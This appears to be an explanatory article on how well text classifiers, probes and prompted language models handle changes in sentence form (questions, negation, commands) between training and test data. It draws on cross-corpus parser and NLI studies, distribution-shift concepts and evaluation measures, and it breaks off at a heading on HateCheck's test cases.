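# Robustness of text classifiers to changes in sentence form between training and test data

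## What sentence form is and why a classifier may depend on it

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed set. Examples include spam filters, sentiment analysers, toxicity detectors and systems that sort customer messages by topic. Developers usually train classifiers on examples that people have labelled, and those examples tend to share a kind of sentence. News reports are mostly statements, for instance, while help-desk queries are largely questions. A detector of false claims trained on plain statements may later receive questions, denials or instructions, and its error rate on them can differ greatly from the rate its developers measured.

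Robustness to sentence form is how reliably a classifier still assigns the correct label when a sentence's form changes. The correct label often stays the same, but it can also become the opposite, and sometimes no label fits. A classifier that gives the same answer regardless of form is therefore not necessarily robust.

### Three common builds

A fine-tuned classifier starts as a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned general patterns of language from a large body of unlabelled text. Developers then train it further on labelled examples of one task. They usually start with BERT or one of its relatives, which convert text into vectors of numbers rather than generate text. According to Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, such a model learns the label set, the annotators' conventions and the input format from its training set, and it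 can learn regularities of sentence form the same way. Developers still use these models because they cost less to run. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that they matched and often beat prompted large language models at one to two orders of magnitude lower cost and latency.

A probe is a much smaller classifier that takes as input a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes at one layer while processing a text. Training the probe leaves the language model unchanged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the linear version as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector, W and b are learned parameters, and g turns the result into a prediction. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to tell unsafe requests from safe ones on a prompt set in which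 the safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words. The probes beat a classifier that received only the text by 0.15 to 0.20 on AUROC, a measure explained below. A probe's high accuracy means that a simple function can recover a property from the activations, but not necessarily that the language model uses that property.

To use a prompted classifier, the user sends a language model the text and a question such as "Is this message a complaint?", with few or no labelled examples. A recent variant, the typed decision model, takes a text and a question with listed options and returns a probability for each option. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) writes these probabilities as p = softmax(z/T), where z holds one score per option and T is a temperature that flattens or sharpens the probabilities. Another variant turns each label into a statement, such as "This text is about health",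 and tests whether the text entails it, so the input contains a second sentence with its own form. Šuppa and Kopčan replaced the published predictor with one typed decision model, Jev, on 46 test sets. Without any task training, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12.

### One proposition in several forms

Sentence form is the way grammar presents a sentence's content. It covers clause type, polarity (affirmative or negative), word order, and whether the sentence stands alone or in a pair. *Statements, questions, and commands*, a linguistics textbook chapter, distinguishes three clause types by function: declaratives for statements, interrogatives for questions, and imperatives for commands. English marks a yes/no question by putting the auxiliary verb before the subject ("Does the clinic…"), and a content question also begins with a word such as "who" or "where". A command has no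 spoken subject and uses the bare verb. Results on English questions may not carry over to other languages, because only about 1% of languages form yes/no questions by reordering words, while 61% of those in the chapter's sample add a question particle.

The table below shows one proposition, that a clinic treats children, in six forms, with the correct label for each form under three tasks. The labels are for a clinic that does treat children. The entailment task is natural language inference (NLI), in which a classifier decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. In the entailment column, each row's sentence is the hypothesis, and the premise is always "The clinic treats patients of every age."

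| Form | Example | Topic | Truth | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | The clinic treats children. | health care | true | entailment |
| Passive | Children are treated by the clinic. | health care | true | entailment |
| Negation | The clinic does not treat children. | health care | false | contradiction |
| Yes/no question | Does the clinic treat children? | health care | none | none |
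| Command | Treat children at the clinic. | health care | none | none |
| NLI pair | The premise, followed by "The clinic treats children." | health care | none for the pair as a unit | entailment |

A change of form is label-preserving if the correct label stays the same, as it does for the passive under all three tasks. It is label-reversing if the correct label flips, as when negation makes a true statement false or turns entailment into contradiction. It is label-voiding if the label no longer applies. For example, questions and commands are neither true nor false, so changing a statement into either one voids a truth label. The category depends on the task as well as the change, since turning a statement into a question voids its truth value but preserves its topic.

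Label-voiding changes are particularly hard to evaluate because a classifier whose only outputs are "true" and "false" returns one of them even for a question. Whether that output counts as an error depends on the experimenter's rule. If the rule is "a question counts as true if its answer is yes", the question in the table gets the same label as the statement, and the change becomes label-preserving. Negation also reverses labels less reliably in tasks other than truth and entailment. "The nurse was not rude" is weaker than praise, so a sentiment label may move only from negative to neutral.

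The visible size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on the label. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification*, give a case that turns on one comma. With the premise "I thank four people", they label the hypothesis "I thank my mother, Anna, Smith and John" as entailment. Without the comma after "mother", Anna is the mother, the list names three people, and the label becomes contradiction. (Read strictly, the entailment runs from the list to the number, but the comma has the same effect on the count.)

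### Distribution shift

A change of form between training and test data is a kind of distribution shift. A labelled dataset can be treated as a sample from a distribution P(x,y) = P(y|x)P(x), where x is a text and y its label. P(x) is the frequency of each text, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label given the text, which in effect defines the task. Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Pretraining on large amounts of text has generally made models more robust to distribution shift, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes modern language models as still vulnerable to many of the shifts that occur in production.

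No method can guarantee that a classifier will be robust to every possible shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, gives an extreme example in which every label flips while the inputs stay the same, so nobody could detect the change from the inputs. Researchers therefore make assumptions about which part of the distribution changes.

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) alone. It occurs when a topic classifier is trained on statements about clinics and tested on questions about clinics, because the texts differ but the rule that links text to topic stays the same. Adding negation is also covariate shift, even though it reverses labels. "The clinic does not treat children" is a different x from the affirmative statement, and a reader can label both correctly with the same rule.

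Label shift is a change in P(y), the frequency of each label, while P(x|y), the mix of texts within each label, stays fixed. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) illustrates it with a bank that routes customer messages. After a service outage, complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten, while the mix of messages within each kind stays the same. To extend the example with invented figures, suppose customers phrase 20% of complaints and 80% of all other messages as questions. The share of questions in the inbox then falls from 74% to 56%, although nobody has changed how they write. The chance that a question is a complaint rises from about 3% to 14%.

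Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), so that the same text has a different correct label. In an example from *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), what counts as local news depends on where the newspaper is. Concept shift could also involve sentence form. For example, annotators for one toxicity dataset might be instructed to mark "Why are you people so stupid?" as toxic, while those for another might be instructed to mark only assertions as toxic. A classifier that receives only the text could not label this question correctly for both datasets.

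Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, use "label shift" for the change in P(y|x) that the textbook chapter calls concept shift. They also note that a covariate shift often comes with a change in P(y|x), for instance when the domain of the texts changes. For example, "It doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but can be praise in a mascara review.

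The standard correction for covariate shift weights each training text by the ratio of its probability in the test distribution to its probability in the training distribution. If questions make up 5% of the training data and 50% of the test data, each training question gets a weight of 10. If the training data contain no questions, the ratio is undefined for questions, and there are no training questions to reweight.

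### Accuracy, F1 and AUROC

Most two-label classifiers compute a score for each text and compare it with a threshold. Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, define the common measures from four counts: true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). Accuracy is (TP + TN) divided by the number of texts. F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), which leaves out true negatives, so a large, easy negative class does not raise it. For a task with several labels, macro-F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores.

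Accuracy can differ between two sentence forms solely because their label frequencies differ. If 10 of 100 questions are toxic, a detector that labels every sentence harmless has an accuracy of 90% and an F1 of 0 on them. If 50 of 100 statements are toxic, the same detector has an accuracy of 50%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a random positive text scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and random scores produce 0.5. A value near 0 means that the scores separate the classes almost perfectly but in reverse order, with positive texts scoring below negative ones. Changing the sign of the scores turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a.

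Negation can produce this result. Suppose a truth classifier gives the true sentence "The clinic treats children" a score of 0.9 and the false sentence "The clinic treats horses" a score of 0.1. If the word "not" has no influence on its scores, the negated versions also receive 0.9 and 0.1, but their truth values have swapped. AUROC is then 1 on the affirmative pair and 0 on the negated pair, whereas a classifier with no signal would get about 0.5 on each. Pooling all four sentences gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which hides two strong signals in opposite directions, so experimenters need to report results for each form separately.

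A value somewhat below 0.5 is weaker evidence of inversion. *Testing the Test* (2026), a study of anomaly detection, attributes many such values to overlap between the classes, which flips the ranking for some held-out classes but not others. Changing the sign does not fix this. Even when the inversion is clean, changing the sign works only if the user knows which texts contain the negation.

### How a classifier comes to depend on form

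In an invented training set, 50% of the statements and 10% of the questions are toxic. The classifier is a logistic regression, a linear model that adds up a weight for each feature of the text to get s, the log-odds of toxicity, and converts s into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). One feature is whether the text is a question. Based on form alone, the log-odds of toxicity are ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 for a statement and ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20 for a question. If words carry the same evidence in both forms, training therefore gives question form a weight of about −2.20.

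A text whose words contribute +1.5 has log-odds of 1.5 as a statement, which gives it a toxicity score of 82%. As a question, it has log-odds of 1.5 − 2.20 = −0.70 and a score of 33%. With the threshold at 50%, the detector flags the statement but not the question.

Training has worked as intended, because among questions like those in the training set, about a third of the ones with this much evidence in their words are toxic. A model without the question feature would do worse on in-distribution test data. The question feature's weight causes errors when the detector is used on a platform where half of the questions are toxic. The right estimate for the example question is then 82%, but the model still returns 33%. To reach the threshold, a question needs words that are about nine times as likely in toxic texts as in harmless ones (e^2.20 ≈ 9), while a statement needs only a ratio above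 one.

AUROC measured on the questions alone would not reveal this failure, because the model subtracts the same 2.20 from every question's score, which does not change their order. *SIFT* (2026) proves more generally that even a perfect ranking does not determine where the scores lie relative to a fixed threshold. Accuracy and F1 on the questions would reveal the failure. AUROC over both forms together would also reveal it, because some toxic questions now score below harmless statements.

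If the training set contains only statements, the data do not determine the question weight. It then depends on where training starts, on any penalty for large weights and, in a fine-tuned model, on pretraining. A fine-tuned model has no predefined question feature, but its input includes the question mark and the position of the auxiliary verb, and training can make its predictions depend on them.

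Real datasets contain regularities of this kind. Hupkes and colleagues cite findings by Gururangan and colleagues and by Poliak and colleagues that models could predict many labels in two popular NLI datasets from the hypothesis alone. Negation in the hypothesis indicated contradiction because of how crowdworkers had written the examples. A model that relies on this cue does well in-distribution but fails on a negated hypothesis that the premise entails. Yang and colleagues treat such cues, which they call distorted features, separately from systematic variation between datasets. Both can lower accuracy when sentence form changes, either because the form is unfamiliar or because the model has learned the wrong association for a familiar one.

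### Form shifts in generalisation research

Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers with 619 experiments on generalisation and classified them along five axes, including the type of generalisation and the source of the shift. Tests of sentence form involve two of these types, and a classifier that is first given questions at test time needs both. Structural generalisation is the ability to process grammatical forms that were missing from the training data, regardless of their meaning. Robustness generalisation is the ability to learn a solution to the task that does not rely on accidental correlations.

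The source of the shift determines how much an experimenter controls, and so what a drop in accuracy can establish. Cross-corpus tests train a classifier on one existing dataset and test it on another for the same nominal task, but form, topic, annotators and label frequencies all vary together. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) tests probes that flag factual errors in medical question answering. A change of writing style lowered AUROC by about 0.10 and a change of medical specialty by about 0.03, while moving to two other corpora lowered it by 0.12 and 0.21. Question format did not explain the loss between corpora, but a cross-corpus comparison alone could not have ruled it out.

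Rewriting studies change only the form of the test sentences, keeping the classifier and, as far as possible, the content fixed. HateCheck, a set of short test cases for hate-speech detectors, includes tests of this sort. Experiments on training data keep the test set and the model design fixed and vary which forms, or which syntactic templates (recurring sequences of parts of speech), appear with which label during training. Studies of probes keep the language model fixed and retrain only the small classifier on top of it. With a prompted classifier, the experimenter can keep the text fixed and reword the question. There is no task training set to compare against, and developers often do not publish the pretraining data, so researchers frequently have to assume that a form is new to the model. Hupkes and colleagues call this an assumed shift.

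## Training on one corpus and testing on another

Some early cross-corpus tests of the shift from statements to questions used parsers, which work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, rather than classifiers. A dependency parser, for instance, links each word to the word it depends on (its head) and names the relation between them, such as subject or object. The parsers described here predate pretrained language models, so their accuracy is mainly of historical interest. Their errors are still informative because they can be traced to specific parts of a question, whereas a classifier outputs only a single label.

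### Newspaper parsers on questions

Petrov, Chang and colleagues (2010), in *Uptraining for Accurate Deterministic Question Parsing*, trained seven parsers on 39,832 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, only 334 of them questions. They tested each parser on other sentences from the newspaper and on QuestionBank, a corpus of questions annotated by hand for grammatical structure. The scores below are the percentage of words for which a parser found both the right head and the right relation.

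| Parser | Type | Newspaper | Questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and colleagues' own | shift-reduce dependency | 84.7 | 60.1 | 24.6 |
| MaltParser | shift-reduce dependency | 84.9 | 62.8 | 22.1 |
| MSTParser | spanning-tree dependency | 86.4 | 67.0 | 19.4 |
| Charniak | constituency | 89.9 | 73.6 | 16.3 |
| Charniak–Johnson | constituency | 91.2 | 75.9 | 15.3 |
| Berkeley | constituency | 90.5 | 79.1 | 11.4 |
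| Berkeley, 2010 version | constituency | 91.6 | 79.9 | 11.7 |

A shift-reduce parser reads a sentence from left to right and commits to one decision at a time, so it cannot undo an early mistake. A constituency parser groups words into nested phrases and compares whole analyses under a grammar, which can impose requirements such as that every sentence contain a verb. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the dependency parsers lost more accuracy because they had no such global constraints. The questions averaged only nine words, so sentence length does not explain the losses.

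Vocabulary explains some of the loss in accuracy on questions. About 7.3% of the words in the questions were missing from the training data, compared with 3.4% in the newspaper test set. The tagger, which assigns parts of speech before a dependency parser runs, fell in accuracy from 95.0% to 88.5%. When Petrov and colleagues gave their own parser the correct parts of speech, its drop in accuracy shrank only from 24.6 points to 19.6, and they concluded that most of the loss came from syntax.

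The individual errors support this. In "What are liver enzymes?", the subject is "enzymes", but the parser labeled "What" as the subject because it comes first, where the subject of a statement usually is. The parser's F1 on subjects was only 41%. For relations that work the same way in questions and statements, such as the link between "the" and its noun, its accuracy was 98.9%.

Even a few questions in the training data made a large difference. Petrov and colleagues removed all 334 questions, less than 1% of the training sentences, and retrained two of the constituency parsers. On QuestionBank, F1 for phrases fell from 85.5% to 52.4% for the Berkeley parser and from 84.5% to 56.4% for the Charniak–Johnson parser. Some of this loss was probably unavoidable, because the annotation scheme has special phrase labels for questions, and a parser cannot output a label that is absent from its training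 data. But the Berkeley parser also fell behind the Charniak–Johnson parser, which suggests that its earlier lead came from making more use of the few questions in its training data.

Petrov and colleagues then tried to repair the fast shift-reduce parser without labelling more questions by hand. In their procedure, uptraining, a fast parser learns from the output of a slower and more accurate one:

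1. Collect unlabelled questions. They sampled two million search queries that began with a word such as "what" or "does" and had at most 160 characters.
2. Parse the questions with the slow parser, in this case the Berkeley parser.
3. Convert its phrase trees into dependencies, the format that the fast parser uses.
4. Add the automatically parsed questions to the newspaper training data, errors included, and retrain the fast parser and its tagger on both.

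Training on 500,000 queries labelled by another parser raised the fast parser's score on questions from 60.1 to 76.9, not far below the other parser's 79.1. Most of the gain came from the first 100,000 queries. Adding 2,000 hand-labelled questions instead gave 78.3, and using both gave 84.1, close to the 84.7 that the original parser reached on newspaper text. When the fast parser trained on its own output, its score rose only to 61.6, so training on questions helped little without better labels.

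### Familiar words in an unfamiliar structure

Most work at the time on adapting parsers to new kinds of text concentrated on new vocabulary and expressions. In *Exploring Difficulties in Parsing Imperatives and Questions*, Hara, Matsuzaki and colleagues (2011) argued that commands and questions pose a separate problem, because their structure can be unfamiliar even when every word is familiar. Their example "Charge something for it" contains only common words, but a tagger trained mostly on statements favours a noun at the start of a sentence and so labels "Charge" as one. Correcting this error requires training examples that begin with a verb, not a larger vocabulary.

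One study tested parsers on 750 commands and 1,241 questions from the Brown Corpus, a collection of fiction and other popular prose, and compared the results with those on the whole corpus. This partly separates the effect of form from that of a new corpus. MaltParser, trained on newspaper text, scored 87.5 on newspaper text, 79.5 on the whole Brown Corpus, 73.4 on the commands and 71.1 on the questions. Its score therefore fell 8 points with the change of corpus and a further 6 to 8 with the change of form. MSTParser lost about 6 points with the change of corpus and a further 4 to 5 with the change of form. The further loss is not purely an effect of form, because many of the commands and questions are also colloquial, such as "Lift, don't shove lift!"

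Retraining on several hundred commands or about a thousand questions raised MaltParser's score to about 80 on each form, still below the 82.6 it reached on the whole Brown Corpus after similar retraining. Some of the remaining errors came from sentences that combine forms. In a command beginning "To find the estimated net farm income, subtract", the parser labeled "find" as the main verb both before and after retraining.

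Questions also take several forms. When Hara and colleagues retrained MaltParser on QuestionBank, its score on the Brown questions fell from 71.1 to 64.0. In samples of about 100 questions from each corpus, 59 from Brown were yes/no questions and none from QuestionBank were, so the retraining used mainly questions with words like "what" and "how".

Part of that drop comes from differences in annotation, though. QuestionBank omits certain grammatical tags that the Brown Corpus includes, so a parser trained on QuestionBank learns coarser labels for some relations, and those labels count as errors when it is tested on Brown. Petrov and colleagues avoided this mismatch by deleting the tags from their newspaper data before training.

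### "Same meaning" in statements and questions

Parsing is the same task for questions and statements, but some classification tasks have a different rule for each. In *Semantic Equivalence Detection*, Rodrigues, Saedi and colleagues (2018) studied classifiers that decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. Two statements are equivalent if either can replace the other in a text without changing the conditions under which the text is true. Two questions are equivalent if any successful answer to one also successfully answers the other.

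These rules can give opposite labels to the same content. The statements "The clinic treats children" and "The clinic turns children away" contradict each other. But the questions "Does the clinic treat children?" and "Does the clinic turn children away?" are equivalent, because a full answer to either one also answers the other. Turning both statements into questions therefore reverses the label, even though it adds no negation.

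Real labels can follow an even looser rule. One pair of duplicates from a programming forum is "Where did the notion of 'one return only' come from?" and "Should I return from a function early or use an if statement?" Explaining where the idea came from would not necessarily tell a programmer whether to follow it.

Rodrigues and colleagues took 7,800 pairs of statements from a news corpus and 7,800 pairs of questions from the website Quora. Half the pairs in each set were equivalent, so guessing would score 50%. A neural network trained on the statements scored 78.4% on other statements and 61.7% on questions. The same kind of network trained on the questions scored 72.8% on other questions and 76.4% on statements.

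Word overlap may explain why transfer worked better from questions to statements than from statements to questions. On BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 100, equivalent statements averaged 49.7 and equivalent questions 31.2, while non-equivalent pairs averaged 17 to 19 in both corpora. A classifier trained on statements can learn to require more overlap than many equivalent questions have. A classifier trained on questions has to accept less overlap, and that lower threshold still separates most equivalent statements from non-equivalent ones.

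However, the comparison favours the statements. The news corpus had too few non-equivalent pairs, so Rodrigues and colleagues created 1,999 of the 3,900 they needed by pairing sentences at random. Two unrelated news sentences are easy to tell apart, which probably raised every score on statements, including the score of the network trained on questions.

### Natural language inference across datasets

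The NLI results in this part date from 2018 to 2020. They cover neural networks up to BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained on more data, and do not indicate how current systems perform.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six models on two large datasets. SNLI has 570,000 sentence pairs, with image captions as premises. MultiNLI has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of speech and writing. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for both, following very similar instructions. A third dataset, SICK, has fewer than 10,000 pairs, so it served only as a test set. Its makers generated it automatically from image and video descriptions to cover constructions such as negation and relative clauses. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the training set before each arrow and the test set after it.

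| Model | SNLI → SNLI | SNLI → MultiNLI | SNLI → SICK | MultiNLI → MultiNLI | MultiNLI → SNLI | MultiNLI → SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 86.1 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 73.1 | 63.8 | 54.1 |
| HBMP | 86.6 | 56.3 | 53.1 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 54.1 |
| ESIM | 88.0 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 76.8 | 66.4 | 47.9 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 61.7 | 55.8 | 77.3 | 68.5 | 50.9 |
| ESIM + ELMo | 88.6 | 64.2 | 56.7 | 80.2 | 69.1 | 51.4 |
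| BERT-base | 90.4 | 75.5 | 56.9 | 84.0 | 80.4 | 55.0 |

Accuracy fell by 24.9 points on average when the test set came from a different dataset than the training data. BERT lost much less accuracy than the other models when trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI, or the reverse, but it had almost no advantage over them on SICK. Training BERT on SNLI and MultiNLI together raised its accuracy on SICK only to 59.1%.

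Some of the errors on SICK occur because its annotation rule differs from SNLI's. In one pair, one sentence describes a child running over fallen leaves and the other describes a child lying on a road covered with dead leaves. SICK labels the pair neutral because both sentences can be true. BERT, trained on SNLI, predicted contradiction, which is the usual SNLI label for two sentences that describe different situations. This is concept shift, which robustness to sentence form would not correct. Other errors do involve form. For the premise "There is no one typing" and the hypothesis "Someone is typing on a keyboard", BERT predicted neutral instead of contradiction. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis printed only a small random sample of errors, so the share of each kind is unknown.

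*Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) trained models on SNLI and tested them on 14 other test sets. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.6% on SNLI to an average of 62.2% on the others. A model that received only the hypothesis scored 66.9% on SNLI, where random guessing gives about 33%. On the other test sets it averaged 45.8%, slightly below the 47.1% from always choosing each set's most common label. The cues that crowdworkers left in SNLI's hypotheses were therefore of little use elsewhere.

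Zhang and colleagues built a much simpler model, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) that uses 19 hand-chosen measures of how similar the premise and hypothesis are. Its accuracy barely fell, from 54.0% on SNLI to 53.2% on the other test sets, where it beat three of the neural networks. It had little accuracy to lose, but the result shows how much of the neural networks' advantage was specific to SNLI.

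They also tried five training methods that discourage a model from relying on cues in the hypothesis. These raised the average accuracy of a simpler neural network on the other test sets from 49.4% to between 49.9% and 52.7%. Either such cues cause only a small part of the loss in accuracy, or the methods reduce the model's reliance on only some of them.

### Pretraining and smaller drops

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that pretrained models lost less performance than older ones on several tasks. In one test, models rated how similar two sentences were, and their score was the correlation between their ratings and human ones, multiplied by 100. When the test sentences changed from image captions to video descriptions, the score of an LSTM, an older type of neural network, fell from 75.7 to 38.3, while the score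 of RoBERTa, a pretrained model, stayed at about 94.

Pretraining did not prevent every drop in performance. When RoBERTa was trained on news headlines, its correlation fell from 91.3 on headlines to 75.5 on pairs of sentences from news articles. In the opposite direction, it fell only from 86.8 to 83.9. Headlines often leave out articles and auxiliary verbs, so sentence form may have contributed, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not test this separately.

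In their tests, BERT trained on MultiNLI's telephone conversations scored 81.4% on that genre, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's tests, BERT lost 3.6 points going from MultiNLI to SNLI and 29.0 going from MultiNLI to SICK. A change of genre therefore seems to lower accuracy less than a change in how the dataset was built. However, crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for all of MultiNLI's genres, so these may differ little in form between genres.

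When no label applies to the new text, a classifier can be judged by whether its confidence reveals this, rather than by its accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues ran this test on film-review classifiers. They set a confidence threshold that caught 95% of the texts that were not film reviews, then counted how many genuine reviews it also rejected. BERT-base rejected 33% of genuine reviews on average, and a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, rejected 88%. The same method could in principle flag questions sent to a truth classifier. However, the unrelated texts in this test came from sources such as newsgroups and image captions and differed from film reviews in much more than form, which probably made them easier to detect.

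### Source drop and target drop

The drops so far compare a model's score on the new corpus with its score on the old one. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, call this difference the source drop and argue that it can mislead, because the new corpus may simply be harder. They propose a second measure, the target drop, which compares the transferred model with a model that trained on the new corpus:

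- source drop = score on the source corpus − score after transfer
- target drop = score of a model trained and tested on the target corpus − score after transfer

In their example, a model scores 90 on its own corpus and 75 on the target corpus, so the source drop is 15 regardless of how well a model trained on the target corpus does. If that second model scores 80, the target drop is only 5, and the other 10 points are the difference in difficulty between the corpora. If it scores only 70, the target drop is −5, which means the transferred model does better than the one trained on the target corpus.

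The next table applies both measures to results from the earlier studies. The target score for the Berkeley parser comes from a version trained on 2,000 questions and no newspaper text.

| Transfer | Source score | After transfer | Target score | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI → MultiNLI | 90.4 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| BERT, MultiNLI → SNLI | 84.0 | 80.4 | 90.4 | 3.6 | 10.0 |
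| Equivalence, statements → questions | 78.4 | 61.7 | 72.8 | 16.8 | 11.1 |
| Equivalence, questions → statements | 72.8 | 76.4 | 78.4 | −3.6 | 2.1 |
| Berkeley parser, newspaper → questions | 90.5 | 79.1 | 78.9 | 11.4 | −0.2 |

For BERT, which direction of transfer looks harder depends on the baseline. Measured by source drop, a model trained on MultiNLI transfers far better than one trained on SNLI, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis concluded that training on several genres helps. Measured by target drop, the MultiNLI model does slightly worse. All six of their models show the same reversal. Target drop is also an imperfect measure here, because SNLI is larger, which gives the model trained on it an advantage.

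The newspaper parser had no target drop compared with the version trained on 2,000 questions. But its target drop was 7.8 points compared with a version trained on both newspaper text and those questions, which scored 86.9. A target drop therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how much target data the comparison model had.

To compare the measures more widely, Calderon and colleagues tested 18 models on seven tasks, covering more than 14,000 transfers. They gave every domain within a task the same amount of training data, balanced the labels in classification tasks and aimed to vary only the topic. For NLI, they used five genres of MultiNLI. DeBERTa-large, a fine-tuned classifier, averaged an F1 of 90.4% when tested on its training genre and 88.9% when tested on other genres. Its largest source drop was 5.5 points, and its largest target drop was 3.1 points. Across the fine-tuned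 NLI models, differences in difficulty between genres accounted for 83% of the variation in source drop but only 6% of the variation in target drop.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that deliberately difficult test sets tend to exaggerate how fragile models are. HANS, a set of NLI pairs described in the next section, is one such test set. The source drop still matters to anyone deploying a classifier. If its developers measured 90% accuracy and it achieves 75% in use, users experience the full 15-point loss, whatever the cause. The target drop indicates how much of that loss retraining could recover, but calculating it requires labelled target data, which the developers may not have.

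### Clinical text in 2026

Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Intent Extraction*, ran a leave-one-corpus-out test, training a classifier on all but one corpus and testing it on the one left out. They gave five corpora of clinical text a common set of labels for planned actions, such as scans and prescriptions. The labels record the type of action, its authority (a proposal, plan, order or option) and its strength, which ranges from firm instructions through conditional ones to prohibitions.

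Sentence form is evidence for some of these labels. "Start warfarin 5 mg" is a command and counts as an order, while "we will follow up" is a statement and counts as a plan. A classifier should therefore use form in this task, but it can mislabel sentences when a new corpus expresses orders or plans in other forms.

The classifier was a logistic regression on the frequencies of words and word pairs. The reference column gives its accuracy when all five corpora contributed to both the training and the test data.

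| Label | Reference | Average of left-out corpora | Discharge follow-ups | Discharge decisions | Patient instructions | Assessment-and-plan notes | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | 79 | 71 | 80 | 92 | 86 | 43 | 54 |
| Authority | 75 | 68 | 76 | 85 | 80 | 50 | 49 |
| Strength | 70 | 61 | 68 | 75 | 76 | 45 | 42 |

The average drops of 7 to 9 points came almost entirely from the assessment-and-plan notes and the dialogue. Apartsin and Aperstein observe that the notes state a plan without the explicit ordering verbs found in discharge documents. On type and authority, the classifier did better on three of the left-out corpora than on the reference.

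They do not give the accuracy of a classifier trained on each corpus alone, so it is unknown how much accuracy is lost by training on a different corpus. Their tests of large language models are a partial substitute. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without task training, identified the type of action correctly in 89% of cases from the assessment-and-plan notes and 86% from the dialogue. The text therefore contained the necessary information, so the simple classifier's 43% and 54% look like failures of transfer. On authority, Claude reached only 62% and 67%, compared with 79% to 92% on the other three corpora, which suggests that the notes and dialogue are also harder to classify on that label. The comparison is rough because Claude had helped produce the labels and the dialogue sample contained only 21 cases.

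### Differences other than form

Apartsin and Aperstein's test, like other cross-corpus tests, cannot show how much of the gap comes from language, label frequencies or annotation, as they note. Label frequencies alone can produce a large drop. An NLI classifier that is right on 90% of entailments, 90% of contradictions and 50% of neutral pairs in every corpus would score 77% on a test set with equal numbers of each label. It would score 67% on the half of SICK that Zhang and colleagues used for testing, where about 57% of pairs are neutral, 29% are entailments and 15% are contradictions. Label frequencies also change the baseline accuracy from always guessing the most common label. BERT failed to beat this baseline on five of Zhang and colleagues' 14 test sets, including one in which 84% of the pairs had the same label.

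A researcher can largely remove the effect of different label frequencies by calculating accuracy for each label separately and averaging the results. Differences in annotation rules are harder to remove, because somebody has to relabel at least one corpus. Apartsin and Aperstein did this using language models and human reviewers, but even with common labels, the corpora still differed in their topics, authors and label frequencies.

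Topic is probably a minor cause of the NLI losses. Calderon and colleagues' models lost only about 1.5 points when trained on one genre of MultiNLI and tested on another, while Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's models lost an average of 24.9 points between datasets. Some of this difference reflects the weaker models of 2018. Sentence form is not the only other possible cause of the losses, because the datasets also differ in how people or programs produced the sentence pairs and in what counts as a contradiction. Researchers who train truth probes on one task and test them on another have the same difficulty isolating the effect of form.

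The source drop can also mask an effect of form. If a classifier loses 8 points because the test sentences are questions, but the question corpus is 8 points easier for other reasons, the source drop is zero. Something similar may have happened with Rodrigues and colleagues' network, which gained 3.6 points when it moved from questions to statements. More than half of the non-equivalent statement pairs were random combinations, which made the test easier and could have offset a loss from the change of form.

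## Rewriting test sentences while keeping their content

Corpora differ in more than sentence form, so experimenters can isolate the effect of form by writing test sentences that keep the topic and vocabulary fixed. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the feature under test, such as "The clinic treats children" and "Does the clinic treat children?" If a trained classifier's predictions on the two sentences differ, the change in form caused the difference.

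A good test set includes both label-preserving and label-reversing changes, because a toxicity detector that ignores the word "not" would pass any test with only label-preserving changes.

Pairs also show how often a change of form affects whether the classifier is right, which separate accuracies can hide. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of statements and 80% of the matching questions. It could be right on both sentences in 60% to 80% of the pairs. At 60%, it gets exactly one sentence right in the other 40% of pairs, even though its accuracy is the same for both forms.

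A functional test is a set of short cases that checks one ability, such as recognising hate speech phrased as a question. The method comes from software engineering, where testers check a program's outputs without inspecting its code, so it also works on commercial classifiers whose training data are secret.

### How HateCheck's cases were written

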